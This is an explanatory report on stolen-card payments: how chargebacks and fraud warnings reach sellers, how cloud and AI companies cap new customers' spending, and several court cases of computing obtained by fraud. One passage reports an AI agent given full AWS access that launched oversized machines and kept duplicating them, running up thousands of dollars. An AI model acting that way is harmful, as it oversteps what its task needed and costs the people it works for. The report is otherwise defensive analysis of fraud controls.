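Some stolen-card payments get past both the fraud score and the identity check, and the seller starts supplying the service. The money may go back to the cardholder's bank within two hours or after more than a year.

### From purchase to final decision

In the earlier example, a thief buys 100 dollars of software credit. If the processor or the issuer declines the payment, the attempt ends within seconds and no money moves. If the issuer approves it and the seller becomes suspicious soon afterwards, the seller can void the payment, which cancels it before the banks settle. According to Stripe's *How disputes work*, the seller can usually do this for about two hours after capture. After that, the seller has to send an ordinary refund.

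If the seller doesn't notice the fraud, the issuer or the cardholder has to spot it. The issuer may then block the card and send the card network an issuer fraud report, which the processor passes to the seller as a warning. The issuer can also open a dispute, a formal claim for the return of the payment. American Express and Discover often begin with an inquiry, in which the issuer asks the seller to explain the charge. Visa and Mastercard no longer use inquiries.

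Opening a dispute starts the chargeback. The network takes the money from Stripe, and Stripe takes it from the seller's balance along with a dispute fee. The seller loses the 100 dollars before anyone reviews its evidence.

| Stage | Usual timing | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | seconds after the order | no money moves |
| Void | up to about two hours after capture | the issuer releases its hold |
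| Issuer fraud report | days to months after the purchase | no money moves |
| Dispute and chargeback | up to 120 days after the purchase | the seller loses the payment and a fee |
| Seller's evidence | up to 7 to 21 days after the dispute opens | no money moves |
| Issuer's decision | up to 60 to 75 days after the evidence | the seller gets the payment back if it wins |

Suppose the thief buys the credit on 1 March and the issuer opens a dispute on 22 March. The seller loses the money that day. If each side takes the longest time allowed, the seller sends its evidence on 12 April and the issuer decides on 26 June. If the issuer rules for the cardholder, the seller loses no more money in June.

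Many sellers never respond to disputes. In *Turning disputes into recovered revenue*, a 2026 Stripe talk, Ishan Virk, the company's head of dispute products, says sellers lost $1.3 billion in 2025 because they did not respond. Stripe handles more than $5 billion of disputes a year, so up to a quarter of the disputed money may be lost this way.

A seller may reasonably ignore a small dispute. Stripe's speakers estimate that contesting one takes 35 dollars of staff time, plus a 15-dollar fee that the seller gets back only if it wins. On a 100-dollar sale, contesting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above about 43 per cent, which is rare when the seller did supply a thief.

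### Deadlines for cardholders

Card networks typically let cardholders dispute a payment within 120 days. If the customer paid in advance, such as for a concert ticket or a holiday, the period generally starts on the date of the event. Virk says disputes can arrive as late as 540 days after the charge, and advance purchases probably account for many of the late ones.

In October 2026, Visa also made an exception to the normal deadline for fraud disputes involving some sellers in the Asia-Pacific region. Visa uses its Merchant Elevated Risk Program to look for concentrated fraud and disputes, particularly at new businesses. If it confirms that a business is high-risk, it can let issuers submit fraud disputes after the deadline, according to Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs*.

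American law sets separate time limits for telling the bank. For debit cards, Regulation E limits a customer's liability to 50 dollars if the customer notifies the bank within two business days (Alashwali, Mysuru Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2024, *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud*). The two days start when the customer learns that the card is lost or stolen, and reporting later can raise the limit to 500 dollars. A customer who does not report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement may also be liable for further unauthorised payments made after the 60 days.

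Regulation Z gives a credit card holder 60 days from the first statement showing a charge to dispute it as a billing error. A charge on the first day of a monthly billing period appears on a statement about 30 days later, so the cardholder has roughly 90 days from the purchase. The network's 120-day limit then leaves the issuer about another month to open a dispute.

### How soon cardholders and issuers notice

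Most people discover fraud well before the 120-day deadline. In *The Financial and Psychological Impact of Identity Theft Among Older Adults*, DeLiema, Burnes and Langton (2021) analysed national surveys by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics from 2014 and 2016. Of more than 2,000 victims aged 65 or over, 45 per cent discovered the misuse within a day, 67 per cent within a week and 81 per cent within a month. About 11 per cent took longer, and 8 per cent did not know how long it took.

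These results are only a rough guide to CNP fraud. They include other kinds of identity theft, such as accounts opened in the victim's name, and leave out younger people. The surveys also leave out victims who never noticed the fraud, which makes discovery look faster than it is. Banking apps may have made discovery faster since 2016.

Alashwali and colleagues asked 150 American victims of card fraud, most of whom had apparently suffered CNP fraud, how they found out. Half saw an unfamiliar charge on a statement or in their account, and 35 per cent received an alert from their bank or card issuer. Of those who learned from an alert, 70 per cent did so within an hour of the payment, compared with 39 per cent of those who checked an account or statement. The researchers suspect the 39 per cent figure is too high, because some people may have counted the time from when they opened the statement.

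A much larger government survey, reported in *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023), found a smaller role for statements. Of people whose existing accounts had been misused, 27 per cent heard about it from a financial institution, 21 per cent noticed fraudulent charges, and 10 per cent noticed missing money. The survey counts hijacked email and social media accounts as well as cards, so it cannot show whether issuers or cardholders usually spot card fraud first.

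An issuer can take longer to act on its own suspicions. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* describes a system that blocked only 30 per cent of compromised cards within a day of the first fraud. The system's first check has about a tenth of a second to run and avoids stopping genuine payments. More thorough checks follow the purchase, but an investigator has to confirm each alert before blocking the card. Confirmation can take from a few minutes to several days, depending partly on how risky the alert looks.

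Even when fraud is discovered quickly, the seller may not know about it, because the seller cannot see that the issuer has blocked the card and has to wait for a fraud report or a dispute.

### How long chargebacks take to reach the seller

No card network or public authority appears to publish the full distribution of these delays. The most detailed figures come from Ant International, the payments company whose fraud model appeared earlier. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted the chargebacks and bank fraud reports that had arrived by late October for payments made in April and May 2026.

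| Days since the payment | Chargebacks received | Chargebacks or bank fraud reports received |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64% | 66% |
| 60 | 85% | 86% |
| 90 | 94% | 94% |
| 120 | 99% | 98% |

The share of chargebacks still to come falls from 36 per cent after 30 days to 15 per cent after 60 and 6 per cent after 90, a drop of about 60 per cent each month. If the first month followed the same pattern, half of all chargebacks would arrive within about 20 days, and the average delay would be about 29 days, close to an older estimate of nearly a month in *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020). The midpoint is probably somewhat later than 20 days, because few cardholders can complain and have their claims processed in the first days.

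These are one company's figures, and some of the chargebacks may concern complaints other than fraud. The percentages also cover only reported cases, so a fraudulent payment for a 20-dollar subscription counts as genuine if the cardholder never notices it.

By the thirtieth day, 88 per cent of the older victims who knew the timing had discovered the misuse, but Ant had received only 64 per cent of its chargebacks. The two groups are too different to compare exactly, but chargebacks should come later than discovery because the victim has to contact the bank and the bank has to file the claim. After two months, a seller that relied only on chargebacks would still not know of about one in seven of these payments.

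### Issuer fraud reports

Visa and Mastercard require issuers to report fraud whether or not they dispute the payment. Visa calls these reports TC40, and Mastercard calls its reporting system SAFE. Stripe forwards the reports to sellers as "early fraud warnings". A warning takes no money from the seller and needs no reply.

Stripe says a warning can arrive after the dispute, because the networks handle reports and disputes in separate systems that are not always in sync. Ant's figures also suggest that the reports give little advance notice. After 30 days, the combined column in the table is less than two percentage points ahead of the chargeback column, and the gap would be much larger if reports usually came weeks before chargebacks. The comparison is rough because the combined column also includes payments that never led to a chargeback.

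Fraud reports are more useful for revealing cases that never become disputes. Stripe now says that about 40 per cent of Visa and Mastercard warnings turn into fraud disputes if the seller does not refund the payment. An older version of Stripe's *How disputes work* implied a figure of about 80 per cent, since it said that about 20 per cent would not.

Stripe does not explain the change. Issuers may be reporting more payments on weaker evidence, or absorbing more of the small losses themselves. Sellers also now settle far more claims before they become formal disputes. A seller that waits for a dispute may now hear nothing more about most of the payments that issuers have flagged. Some of those payments will be genuine, but others will be thefts for which the issuer has absorbed the loss.

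The lower rate also changes when a refund makes financial sense. Let A be the price, F the dispute fee and q the chance that a warning becomes a dispute. A refund costs the seller A. Waiting costs q(A + F) on average, assuming the seller loses every dispute. A refund is therefore cheaper when

A < qF / (1 − q).

With a 15-dollar fee, the break-even price for a refund is 60 dollars if 80 per cent of warnings become disputes, but only 10 dollars if 40 per cent do. Stripe's advice hardly changed between the two versions. It recommends refunding payments up to about the size of the dispute fee and advises against refunding those more than 35 per cent above the fee. Those limits fit a dispute rate of 50 to 57 per cent. The advice could still be right if small payments are disputed more often than average, or if it allows for staff time.

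Refunding the 100-dollar software purchase costs the seller 100 dollars, while waiting costs 46 dollars on average, so the seller is better off keeping the money for now. It can still suspend the account while it checks the customer's identity. A seller that responds to the warning by considering only whether to refund may skip both steps, and the thief can keep using the credit.

### Visa's Acquirer Monitoring Program

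The networks also add up fraud reports and disputes to find sellers with too many. In its fact sheet on the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP), Visa gives this formula for card-not-present payments:

VAMP ratio = (issuer fraud reports + disputes) / settled payments

The disputes include complaints unrelated to fraud. Visa leaves out disputes that the seller settled early through approved services, and fraud reports where the seller has strong enough evidence that the cardholder was an existing customer.

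Since 1 April 2026, Visa has classed a seller as "excessive" in most regions if its ratio is at least 1.5 per cent and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. The limit in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific was previously 2.2 per cent. It is still 2.2 per cent in Visa's region covering Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where the minimum is 150 cases worth at least 75,000 dollars.

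The minimum of 1,500 cases excludes most small companies. A seller with 20,000 payments a month would reach it only at a ratio of 7.5 per cent. Small sellers can still come under pressure from their acquirers, because Visa also measures the ratio across all of an acquirer's payments. According to *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*, a help page from the processor Checkout.com, Visa has classed acquirers as "above standard" at 0.5 per cent since January 2026 and classes them as "excessive" at 0.7 per cent. An acquirer therefore has reason to act against a seller whose ratio is well below 1.5 per cent.

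Visa can count one fraudulent payment twice, once as a fraud report and once as a dispute. Suppose a seller has 100,000 payments in a month and receives 1,000 fraud reports. If 40 per cent of the reported payments become disputes and customers dispute another 200 payments for other reasons, Visa counts 1,600 cases. The ratio is 1.6 per cent, so the seller is over both limits. If the seller had refunded all 1,000 reported payments in time to prevent those 400 disputes, the count would have been 1,200 and the ratio 1.2 per cent. A seller close to the limit can therefore save money by making refunds that would look wasteful if each payment were considered alone, especially as Stripe's speakers put fines in monitoring programmes at 50 to 150 dollars per dispute.

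The ratio can be misleadingly low at a fast-growing company, because Visa counts a report or dispute in the month it arrives, not the month of the payment. Stripe's *Measuring disputes* gives the example of a seller that takes 1,000 payments and receives 10 disputes in the same week, seven of them about earlier payments. If a company's sales doubled every month and each case arrived a month after the payment, a true rate of 2.4 per cent would appear as 1.2 per cent. Once sales stopped growing, the measured ratio would double even if fraud had not become more common.

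VAMP treats card testing, or enumeration, separately. Visa flags a seller if at least 300,000 of its authorisation attempts in a month look like enumeration and these make up at least 20 per cent of its total attempts. Both approved and declined attempts count. Stripe says Visa does not charge fines for exceeding these limits.

Mastercard's main programme starts at a lower volume. It covers sellers whose chargebacks in a month number at least 100 and equal at least 1.5 per cent of the previous month's payments. Fines begin in the second month at 1,000 dollars and can eventually reach 100,000 dollars a month, or 200,000 for sellers with the highest chargeback rates.

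Visa has another programme for American sellers that use 3-D Secure. A seller loses the liability shift on its authenticated domestic payments if issuers report at least 75,000 dollars of fraud on those payments in a month and the fraud is at least 0.9 per cent of their value. The loss lasts until the seller leaves the programme. This gives a large seller some reason to look for fraud even when the issuer bears the loss.

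These programmes encourage sellers to improve their checks, but they are too slow to stop a particular thief. Visa calculates its figures after the month ends, and neither network tells a seller which customer accounts to close.

### Why a reversal does not switch off the service

A chargeback returns money through the acquirer, and a fraud report adds a warning to the payment record. Neither changes the customer's account or credit, which are stored on the seller's servers. The issuer usually does not know which customer account the payment funded.

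The service stops early only if the seller connects the payment to the customer's account and suspends that account. Stripe can automatically notify the seller's software when a fraud warning or dispute arrives, so the seller can program an immediate suspension. If the finance department handles disputes and another team manages customers, the money may go back while the account stays open. A seller may also deliberately leave the account open because it believes the real cardholder made the purchase and it wants to contest the dispute.

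Automatic refunds can make this separation worse. Stripe lets sellers set rules that settle a claim before it becomes a formal dispute, for instance by refunding every fraud claim under 100 dollars. This avoids the dispute fee and keeps the case out of the VAMP ratio. The number of disputes settled this way on Stripe grew elevenfold between 2022 and 2025. But no employee has to look at the case, so a rule that only refunds the payment leaves the thief's account working.

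Several subscription payments may go through before anyone disputes them. In an example from Stripe, a cardholder disputes three recurring charges of $50 each, and the issuer combines them into one dispute for $150. If the charges were monthly, the service could have run for at least two months before the dispute.

A thief may spend prepaid credit before the seller receives the first notice. If the thief in the earlier example spends all 100 dollars between 1 and 21 March, the seller has no credit left to cancel when the dispute opens on 22 March.

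## How cloud and AI companies limit what a new customer can use

Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet. They can give a new customer a powerful machine within minutes, and they cannot recover computing time once it is used. During each stolen hour, the company pays for electricity and cannot rent the machine to anyone else. Cloud companies also often bill after use, so a thief can run up a much larger bill than the card issuer approved.

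### How much one account can cost the seller

The seller's exposure is the most it can lose on an account before it stops the service. It depends on the customer's credit ceiling (C), spending rate (r) and time to cut-off (T):

exposure = min(C, r × T)

The credit ceiling is the largest amount a customer can use without making a payment that will stand. Credit bought with a stolen card counts towards the ceiling because a chargeback can reverse the payment.

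Suppose the ceiling is 500 dollars and a thief uses 10 dollars of computing an hour. A seller that closes the account after 24 hours loses 240 dollars at its list price, and closing it after 12 hours would halve the loss. The thief reaches the ceiling after 50 hours, so a seller that takes four days loses the same 500 dollars as one that takes a week. The true cost is lower than the list price. The computing company in the earlier example, with its 30 per cent margin, spends 350 dollars to supply 500 dollars' worth.

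The formula gives the loss from one account, so a thief with ten accounts could cause ten times that loss. Sellers use several controls that affect different parts of the calculation.

| Control | What it mainly reduces |
|---|---|
| Prepayment | credit ceiling |
| Card hold | credit ceiling, if the card is genuine |
| Billing at spending thresholds | credit ceiling |
| Monthly spending cap | credit ceiling |
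| Low quota of machines or requests | spending rate |
| Approval for graphics processors | spending rate |
| Identity or business check | number of accounts |
| Monitoring for abusive use | time to cut-off |

### Prepayment, card holds and billing thresholds

Prepayment removes nearly all the risk that a customer will use the service and then refuse to pay. It does less against stolen cards, because the cardholder can still dispute the purchase of credit. It still limits the loss to the credit the thief has bought, and each further purchase has to pass fraud scoring and the issuer's checks.

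Some sellers take back prepaid credit when the payment for it is disputed or refunded. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, the company removes an equivalent amount of credit from the account, so a thief doesn't keep unspent credit after a refund.

Automatic top-ups can increase how much a customer can spend while no one is monitoring the account. Runpod, which rents out graphics processors, attempts at most one automatic top-up an hour, according to its *Billing overview*. OpenAI sets the maximum top-up based on the customer's usage and payment history.

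A seller that bills later can place a hold on the customer's card before the service starts. This protects the seller if the account is empty, but not if the card is stolen.

A seller that bills after use can also charge the card as soon as the unpaid total reaches a threshold. If a customer uses 80 dollars of computing a day, the debt can reach 2,400 dollars under monthly billing, while a 200-dollar threshold triggers a charge after two and a half days. If the issuer has blocked the card by then, the charge fails and the seller learns of a problem weeks earlier than it would with monthly billing.

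According to Together AI's *What is my negative balance limit?* (2025), customers who had bought at least 5 dollars of credit could use up to 100 dollars more before paying. The company charged the debt to their card at the start of each month.

### Quotas and approval for graphics processors

A quota limits how much computing a customer can use at once. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, measures quotas in virtual processors, which are shares of a physical processor. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default quota of five for standard machines in each region, and zero for machines with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI work needs. AWS raises quotas as customers use more, and customers can also request an increase.

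Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* describes a similar system, in which new accounts have an overall limit on GPUs and customers must request more. A customer with a GPU quota of zero cannot spend anything on GPUs, even if the card appears legitimate. Before approving a request, the provider can also ask about the intended use or wait for a payment history.

Quotas on one account are less useful if the same person can open many accounts. Google considers a customer's previous use and any penalties for abuse when it decides how many projects (separate workspaces with their own quotas) the customer may have. According to Google's *Project quota requests*, it may also require a payment before it grants more.

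Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts. Runpod, for example, requires customers to complete any applicable identity check before their first cryptocurrency payment. A thief who bought the victim's personal details along with the card may still pass a simple check, so such a check is better at preventing repeat accounts than at proving that a customer is honest.

### Published limits in 2026

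AI companies often sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests directly. By 2026 the large AI companies required most new API customers to prepay. Google's *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend* announced the change for new American accounts in April, with other countries to follow. Anthropic's customers also buy credit before use, according to Classmethod's developer guide *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits*.

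These companies also cap monthly use, but they have different rules for raising the cap. OpenAI bases its caps on the total credit a customer has bought (*Rate limits*), and Google adds a minimum time since the first payment (*Billing*). Anthropic says in *Rate limits* that it bases its caps on usage history and account standing, and that it starts some new customers below its standard limits to prevent fraud. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, no deposit or purchase raises a customer's cap.

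| Provider and service | When new customers usually pay | Main published limits |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, rented machines | after use | 5 virtual processors and no GPUs by default |
| Google Cloud, rented machines | after use | overall GPU limit, raised on request |
| Runpod, rented GPUs | before use | $80 an hour by default |
| Together AI, AI models | before use, then partly on credit | $100 of credit |
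| OpenAI, AI models | before use | $500 a month, rising to $200,000 |
| Anthropic, AI models | before use | $500 a month or less, rising to $200,000 |
| Google, Gemini API | before use | $250 a month, rising to $100,000 or more |

An OpenAI customer with a 200,000-dollar monthly cap and 100 dollars of prepaid credit can use little more than 100 dollars of service, because even the largest caps are not loans. Among smaller firms, Hyperbolic also sells credit in advance, and *How to Manage Serverless Inference Prepayment* describes prepaid balances for AI models at DigitalOcean, a mid-sized cloud company.

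OpenAI's published rules used to include waiting periods. *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes an earlier version that required $1,000 in payments and at least 30 days for a cap of $10,000 a month. The current version lists no waiting periods. Google still requires three days and $100 in payments for a $2,000 cap, and 30 days and $1,000 for its highest tier.

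A 30-day wait helps against stolen cards because it gives the seller time to hear about the fraud. In Ant International's figures, about two-thirds of chargebacks had arrived by then, while a three-day wait would catch only the quickest complaints. OpenAI may get some of the same protection by also limiting the balance an account can hold based on its payment history.

### Billing delays and two large bills

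A seller can enforce a limit only as quickly as it measures the customer's usage. Runpod calculates charges every five minutes, and Google's billing data for the Gemini API can arrive about ten minutes late. OpenAI warns customers not to rely on their prepaid balance to stop usage instantly.

A customer can exceed the ceiling by the spending rate multiplied by the length of the delay. At 80 dollars an hour, a five-minute delay adds about 7 dollars, a ten-minute delay about 13 dollars, and a one-day delay 1,920 dollars.

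AWS's cost data can be up to a day late, according to *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, a July 2026 article in the software trade publication InfoQ. The article describes two customers who ran up large bills before anyone noticed, though neither case involved a stolen card.

In May 2026, someone gave an AI agent full access to their AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, then repeatedly ran the same set-up instructions, which created duplicates. The owner noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531. AWS then reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the scan.

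In the other case, attackers stole a three-person agency's access keys, the codes that software uses to log in. They used the keys to run Anthropic's Claude models through AWS, which cost the agency 14,000 dollars in a day, compared with its normal spending of 10 to 15 dollars a month. The agency had planned to use a cheap model, but its keys gave access to all of them.

These accounts had looser limits than a new account should have. The default quota of five virtual processors would have prevented the agent from starting a single one of its 48-processor machines. The cases are a poor guide to what a thief could do with a new account and a stolen card, but they show how fast spending can rise when limits are loose. The agency's bill, for example, averaged at least 583 dollars an hour.

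Monitoring activity is much faster than monitoring cost. AWS records the start of a machine or a request to an AI model within minutes, but the charge may not appear until the next day. If someone had responded to an activity alert within 15 minutes, the agency would have lost about $146 at the average rate. Responding that quickly requires an alert that can distinguish an attack from a sudden burst of genuine work, and a person or program able to stop the attack.

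AWS has begun to let customers set a spending limit that stops a project's machines once the project reaches it. In August 2026, only some customers could use this feature. The limit protects customers from mistakes and stolen keys, but it gives AWS little protection from a thief who opened the account, since the thief has no reason to turn it on.

### Free-trial abuse and unpaid bills

A free trial lets a customer use the service before paying. Some people open many accounts to repeat a trial, or register a card they know will fail when the subscription begins. AI companies are attractive targets because they give away expensive computing in each trial.

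*How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* (Lin and Wang) reports that Stripe detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. Sands told Every, a technology publication, that such abuse had quadrupled in six months. Both figures are based on abuse that Stripe detected while it was introducing a new detection model, so better detection may account for some of the growth.

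In two months, Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies and estimated that this saved $4.4 million in computing costs. That is about $8 a trial, which suggests that trials already have low usage limits and that most of the loss comes from the number of accounts. Subscription Insider's *Stripe's AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* gives another Stripe figure from spring 2026, more than 3.3 million risky sign-ups blocked in a month at eight AI companies.

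Stripe links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to people who open several accounts, according to Bakouch. Some want to reuse a trial or discount, and others spread stolen-card payments over many accounts to delay detection. Stripe has not published how many sign-ups fall into each group, so the figure does not measure how common stolen cards are.

Even a customer who uses their own card can run up thousands of dollars in computing charges during a month and never pay the invoice. Stripe's *Pay-as-you-go abuse evaluation* describes a model that estimates this risk while the bill is still growing. The seller can then send an early invoice, which reduces how much the customer can owe before paying, or restrict the account, which cuts off service sooner.

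Stripe's *Defend against customer abuse, from sign-up to usage* puts worldwide business losses from unpaid bills, trial abuse and refund abuse at 200 billion dollars in a year. Stripe sells protection against all three. The total covers every industry, so it is of little use for estimating losses at AI companies in particular.

### The American proposal to identify cloud customers

Banks must check who their customers are, and the US government has considered a similar duty for cloud companies. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to write rules requiring American providers to verify foreign customers' identities. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explains that President Biden extended the plan in October 2023 to foreign companies that resell American cloud services, and added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

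The department's proposal, published in January 2024, would require each provider to have a written customer identification programme suited to its business. According to the National Law Review, the department could also restrict access by certain foreign customers or by customers in certain countries. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that providers would have a year to set up their programmes once the rule became final.

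The rule still appears to be only a proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the text. In 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still described the final rule as forthcoming. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it would have good reason to announce a new legal requirement for them.

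Even a final rule might do little about stolen cards, because it is aimed at foreign hackers and foreign AI developers. A provider could follow it without checking whether an American customer owned the card. The rule could still make repeat accounts harder to open, especially if providers found it simpler to check everyone than to work out who was foreign.

### What tighter checks cost honest customers

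Identity checks require spending on staff, software and record-keeping, and a small provider has fewer customers to share the fixed costs. The trade group i2Coalition, most of whose members are small or medium-sized businesses, responded formally to the Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer requirements in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Slack, Duffy and colleagues warn in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal's broad definition would also cover services that do not rent out large computers, such as those that translate web addresses.

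The checks also reduce privacy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects that foreign customers would have to answer detailed questions about who owns them and how they use the service. Providers would have to keep personal information about their customers, which thieves could steal.

GPU quotas already block some small customers. In *Request for Support*, Al-Saffar describes doctoral research on human DNA that stalled because his Google GPU quota stayed at zero after he enabled billing. A developer of Korean speech software asks in *Unable to increase GPU quota* for one GPU for 50 to 100 hours a month, which would cost 35 to 140 dollars. Google's system automatically rejected the request. In *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*, another paying customer quotes a refusal based on their usage history.

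People post on forums when something goes wrong, so these cases do not show how often providers refuse honest customers. But Jamison (2026) makes a similar complaint on AWS's own website, in *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, calling the request process complex and error-prone for AI start-ups.

The speech developer's figures help explain why a provider might refuse. At the upper estimate of 140 dollars for 100 hours, a company with a 30 per cent margin would earn 42 dollars a month from the developer. A thief who ran the same GPU continuously for 30 days would use about 1,000 dollars of computing, which would cost the company roughly 700 dollars to supply, or about what it would earn in a month from 17 such developers.

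If the company stopped the thief after one day, the computing would cost it only about 24 dollars, not counting any dispute fee. The company's monthly profit from one honest developer would cover that, so fast detection would let it loosen its GPU quotas as well as make its checkout more lenient.

Blocking particular kinds of card, such as virtual cards, would also exclude many honest customers. A virtual card has a number that a bank or card company issues for limited use. Trial abusers often use these cards because the number can expire before the first bill, but Sands says they also account for about 15 per cent of legitimate card payments at AI companies.

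## How long services bought by payment fraud have lasted

In the best-known court cases, fraudsters used millions of dollars' worth of cloud services over several months. Most fraudulent accounts end much sooner. In the most detailed published measurements, which come from search advertising, the typical fraudulent account lasted less than a day.

The usable window covers only one account. A fraudster who loses that account can open another, so a campaign may run for years even if each account lasts only hours.

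### Ho Jun Jia's 5.4 million dollars of computing

The clearest case of computing bought with a stolen card is that of Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean. In 2017 he acquired the personal data of 70 people through a dark-web forum, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files*. Ho took over the online card account of one of them, a co-founder of the American company Riot Games, posed as him, and opened accounts with AWS and Google. He used the companies' computers to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that help maintain a digital currency in return for new coins.

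Ho used about $5.2 million of services at AWS and $250,000 at Google, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Star. The AWS purchases ran from November 2017 to January 2018, at most 92 days, so he used an average of at least $56,000 of computing a day. He was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*.

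A new customer could not normally spend that fast. American prosecutors alleged that Ho tricked the providers into granting him more computing power, higher account privileges and deferred billing. According to the indictment, quoted by the security news site SecureWorld, he also benefited from the victim's connection with a company that was already a sizeable AWS customer. The victim's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud, which probably made the account look more trustworthy.

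Deferred billing also delayed the usual warnings, because until the seller charges the card, the cardholder has nothing to notice and the issuer has nothing to decline or reverse. AWS kept supplying Ho after he left a bill of $1.8 million unpaid, and suspended the account in January 2018, after repeated email requests for payment had failed. AWS therefore appears to have acted because of the debt, not because of a fraud score or a chargeback.

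Ho's mining outlasted the suspended AWS account, whether it ran from November 2017 to March 2018, as the Singapore Police Force says, or from October 2017 to February 2018, as stated in the American indictment.

Ho later tried the same scheme at AWS with another man's details and obtained 21 dollars' worth of computing, compared with about 250,000 times as much under the first identity. AWS may have become more alert, or the second identity may have lacked the first one's credit and business connections. Either way, the first account is a poor guide to what someone with a stolen card can usually get.

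A Singapore court sentenced Ho to 10 years in prison in 2022 for this and other offences. The providers refunded the victim's payments, so they bore the loss.

### Charles Parks's unpaid bills

Charles Parks, from Nebraska, obtained months of cloud computing without a stolen card. Between January and August 2021 he used more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers and did not pay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He registered accounts under various names and businesses, and told one provider that he was building a training company for 10,000 students, but the company did not exist.

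The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) describes how Parks obtained the same two advantages as Ho: higher service levels and deferred billing. Parks also deflected the providers' questions about his unpaid balances. His case suggests that Ho was able to keep using the services for so long at least as much because of credit as because of the stolen card.

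Parks set up five accounts at one of the providers. Prosecutors alleged that he twice began using a new account within a day of the provider suspending the previous one for non-payment and fraudulent activity, according to Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. If the five accounts had run one after another for the whole eight months, they would have averaged about seven weeks each, but some may have overlapped, and others may have lasted only days.

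Parks later boasted that he had spent ten days creating a mining program and then "didn't work the rest of the year". The program may have run the mining, but Parks still had to answer the providers' questions and persuade them to extend credit.

A judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison in August 2025. He had mined nearly 1 million dollars of cryptocurrency, or about 28 cents for each dollar of computing he used. Ho sold 203 of his 1,468 units of Ether for about 350,000 Singapore dollars. At that price, all 1,468 would have been worth about a third as much as the computing he used. An honest miner would have lost money at those rates, but someone who never pays for the computing can still profit.

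### PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts

PurpleUrchin, another mining campaign, took very little from each of many accounts. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed more than 250 gigabytes of data connected with the campaign. In *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, Unit 42 reports that the group behind it had created more than 130,000 accounts with cloud companies, about 100,000 of them at Heroku. In November 2022 the group's software was opening three to five accounts a minute at GitHub, a site where programmers store and run code.

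The group mostly used free trials and other limited free allowances. It also left bills unpaid on some accounts, which Unit 42 believes it opened with false or possibly stolen cards. One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was 190 dollars, though it suspects there were larger ones elsewhere. A thief would need more than 27,000 accounts with that balance to match what Ho obtained from AWS.

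Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019, so the campaign lasted more than three years. The campaign's length is almost no indication of how long each account lasted, because the group used an account until it reached its time or spending limit and then abandoned it. In many cases, the limit probably ended the service before the provider detected any fraud.

### Cases from 2026

The software company ChatPRD had a similar problem on a smaller scale, though it involved abuse of free offers rather than card theft. Its founder, Vo (2026), says in *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder* that abuse of its AI service cost tens of thousands of dollars in a year. People repeatedly claimed free trials and resold promotional codes, and one group ran the service around the clock as a source of computing power. Vo eventually ended free trials.

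Some services end before anyone can reverse the payment. PYMNTS's *Scammers Use Stolen Cards to Fulfill Fake Dumpster Rental Ads* (2026) describes a scam in which a homeowner pays a bogus seller to rent a dumpster. The scammer uses a stolen card to order a real one, which the homeowner receives. When the bank reverses the charge, the company that arranged the rental can bear the loss. By then the rental is over and the company has nothing to cut off, so a faster chargeback would not help it.

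The largest recent bills come from stolen access rather than stolen cards. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports findings by Google's security teams that attackers who hijacked companies' access to AI models sometimes ran up more than 100,000 dollars in a day. *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach*... (TechRadar, 2026) describes attackers who stole keys belonging to a hosting company's customers and used them for about 740,000 dollars' worth of AI services. The victims were existing customers, whose limits are normally much higher than a new account's.

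| Case | How the fraudster avoided paying | Duration | Value used | What ended the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, first AWS account | stolen identity and card, deferred billing | up to three months | about $5.2 million | AWS suspended it over unpaid bills |
| Ho, later AWS account | another man's details | not reported | $21 | not reported |
| Parks, several accounts | false business claims, deferred billing | about eight months in total | more than $3.5 million | suspensions, at least two of which he followed with a new account |
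| PurpleUrchin, more than 130,000 accounts | free allowances, false or possibly stolen cards | more than three years in total | $190 in one of the largest unpaid balances | account limits |
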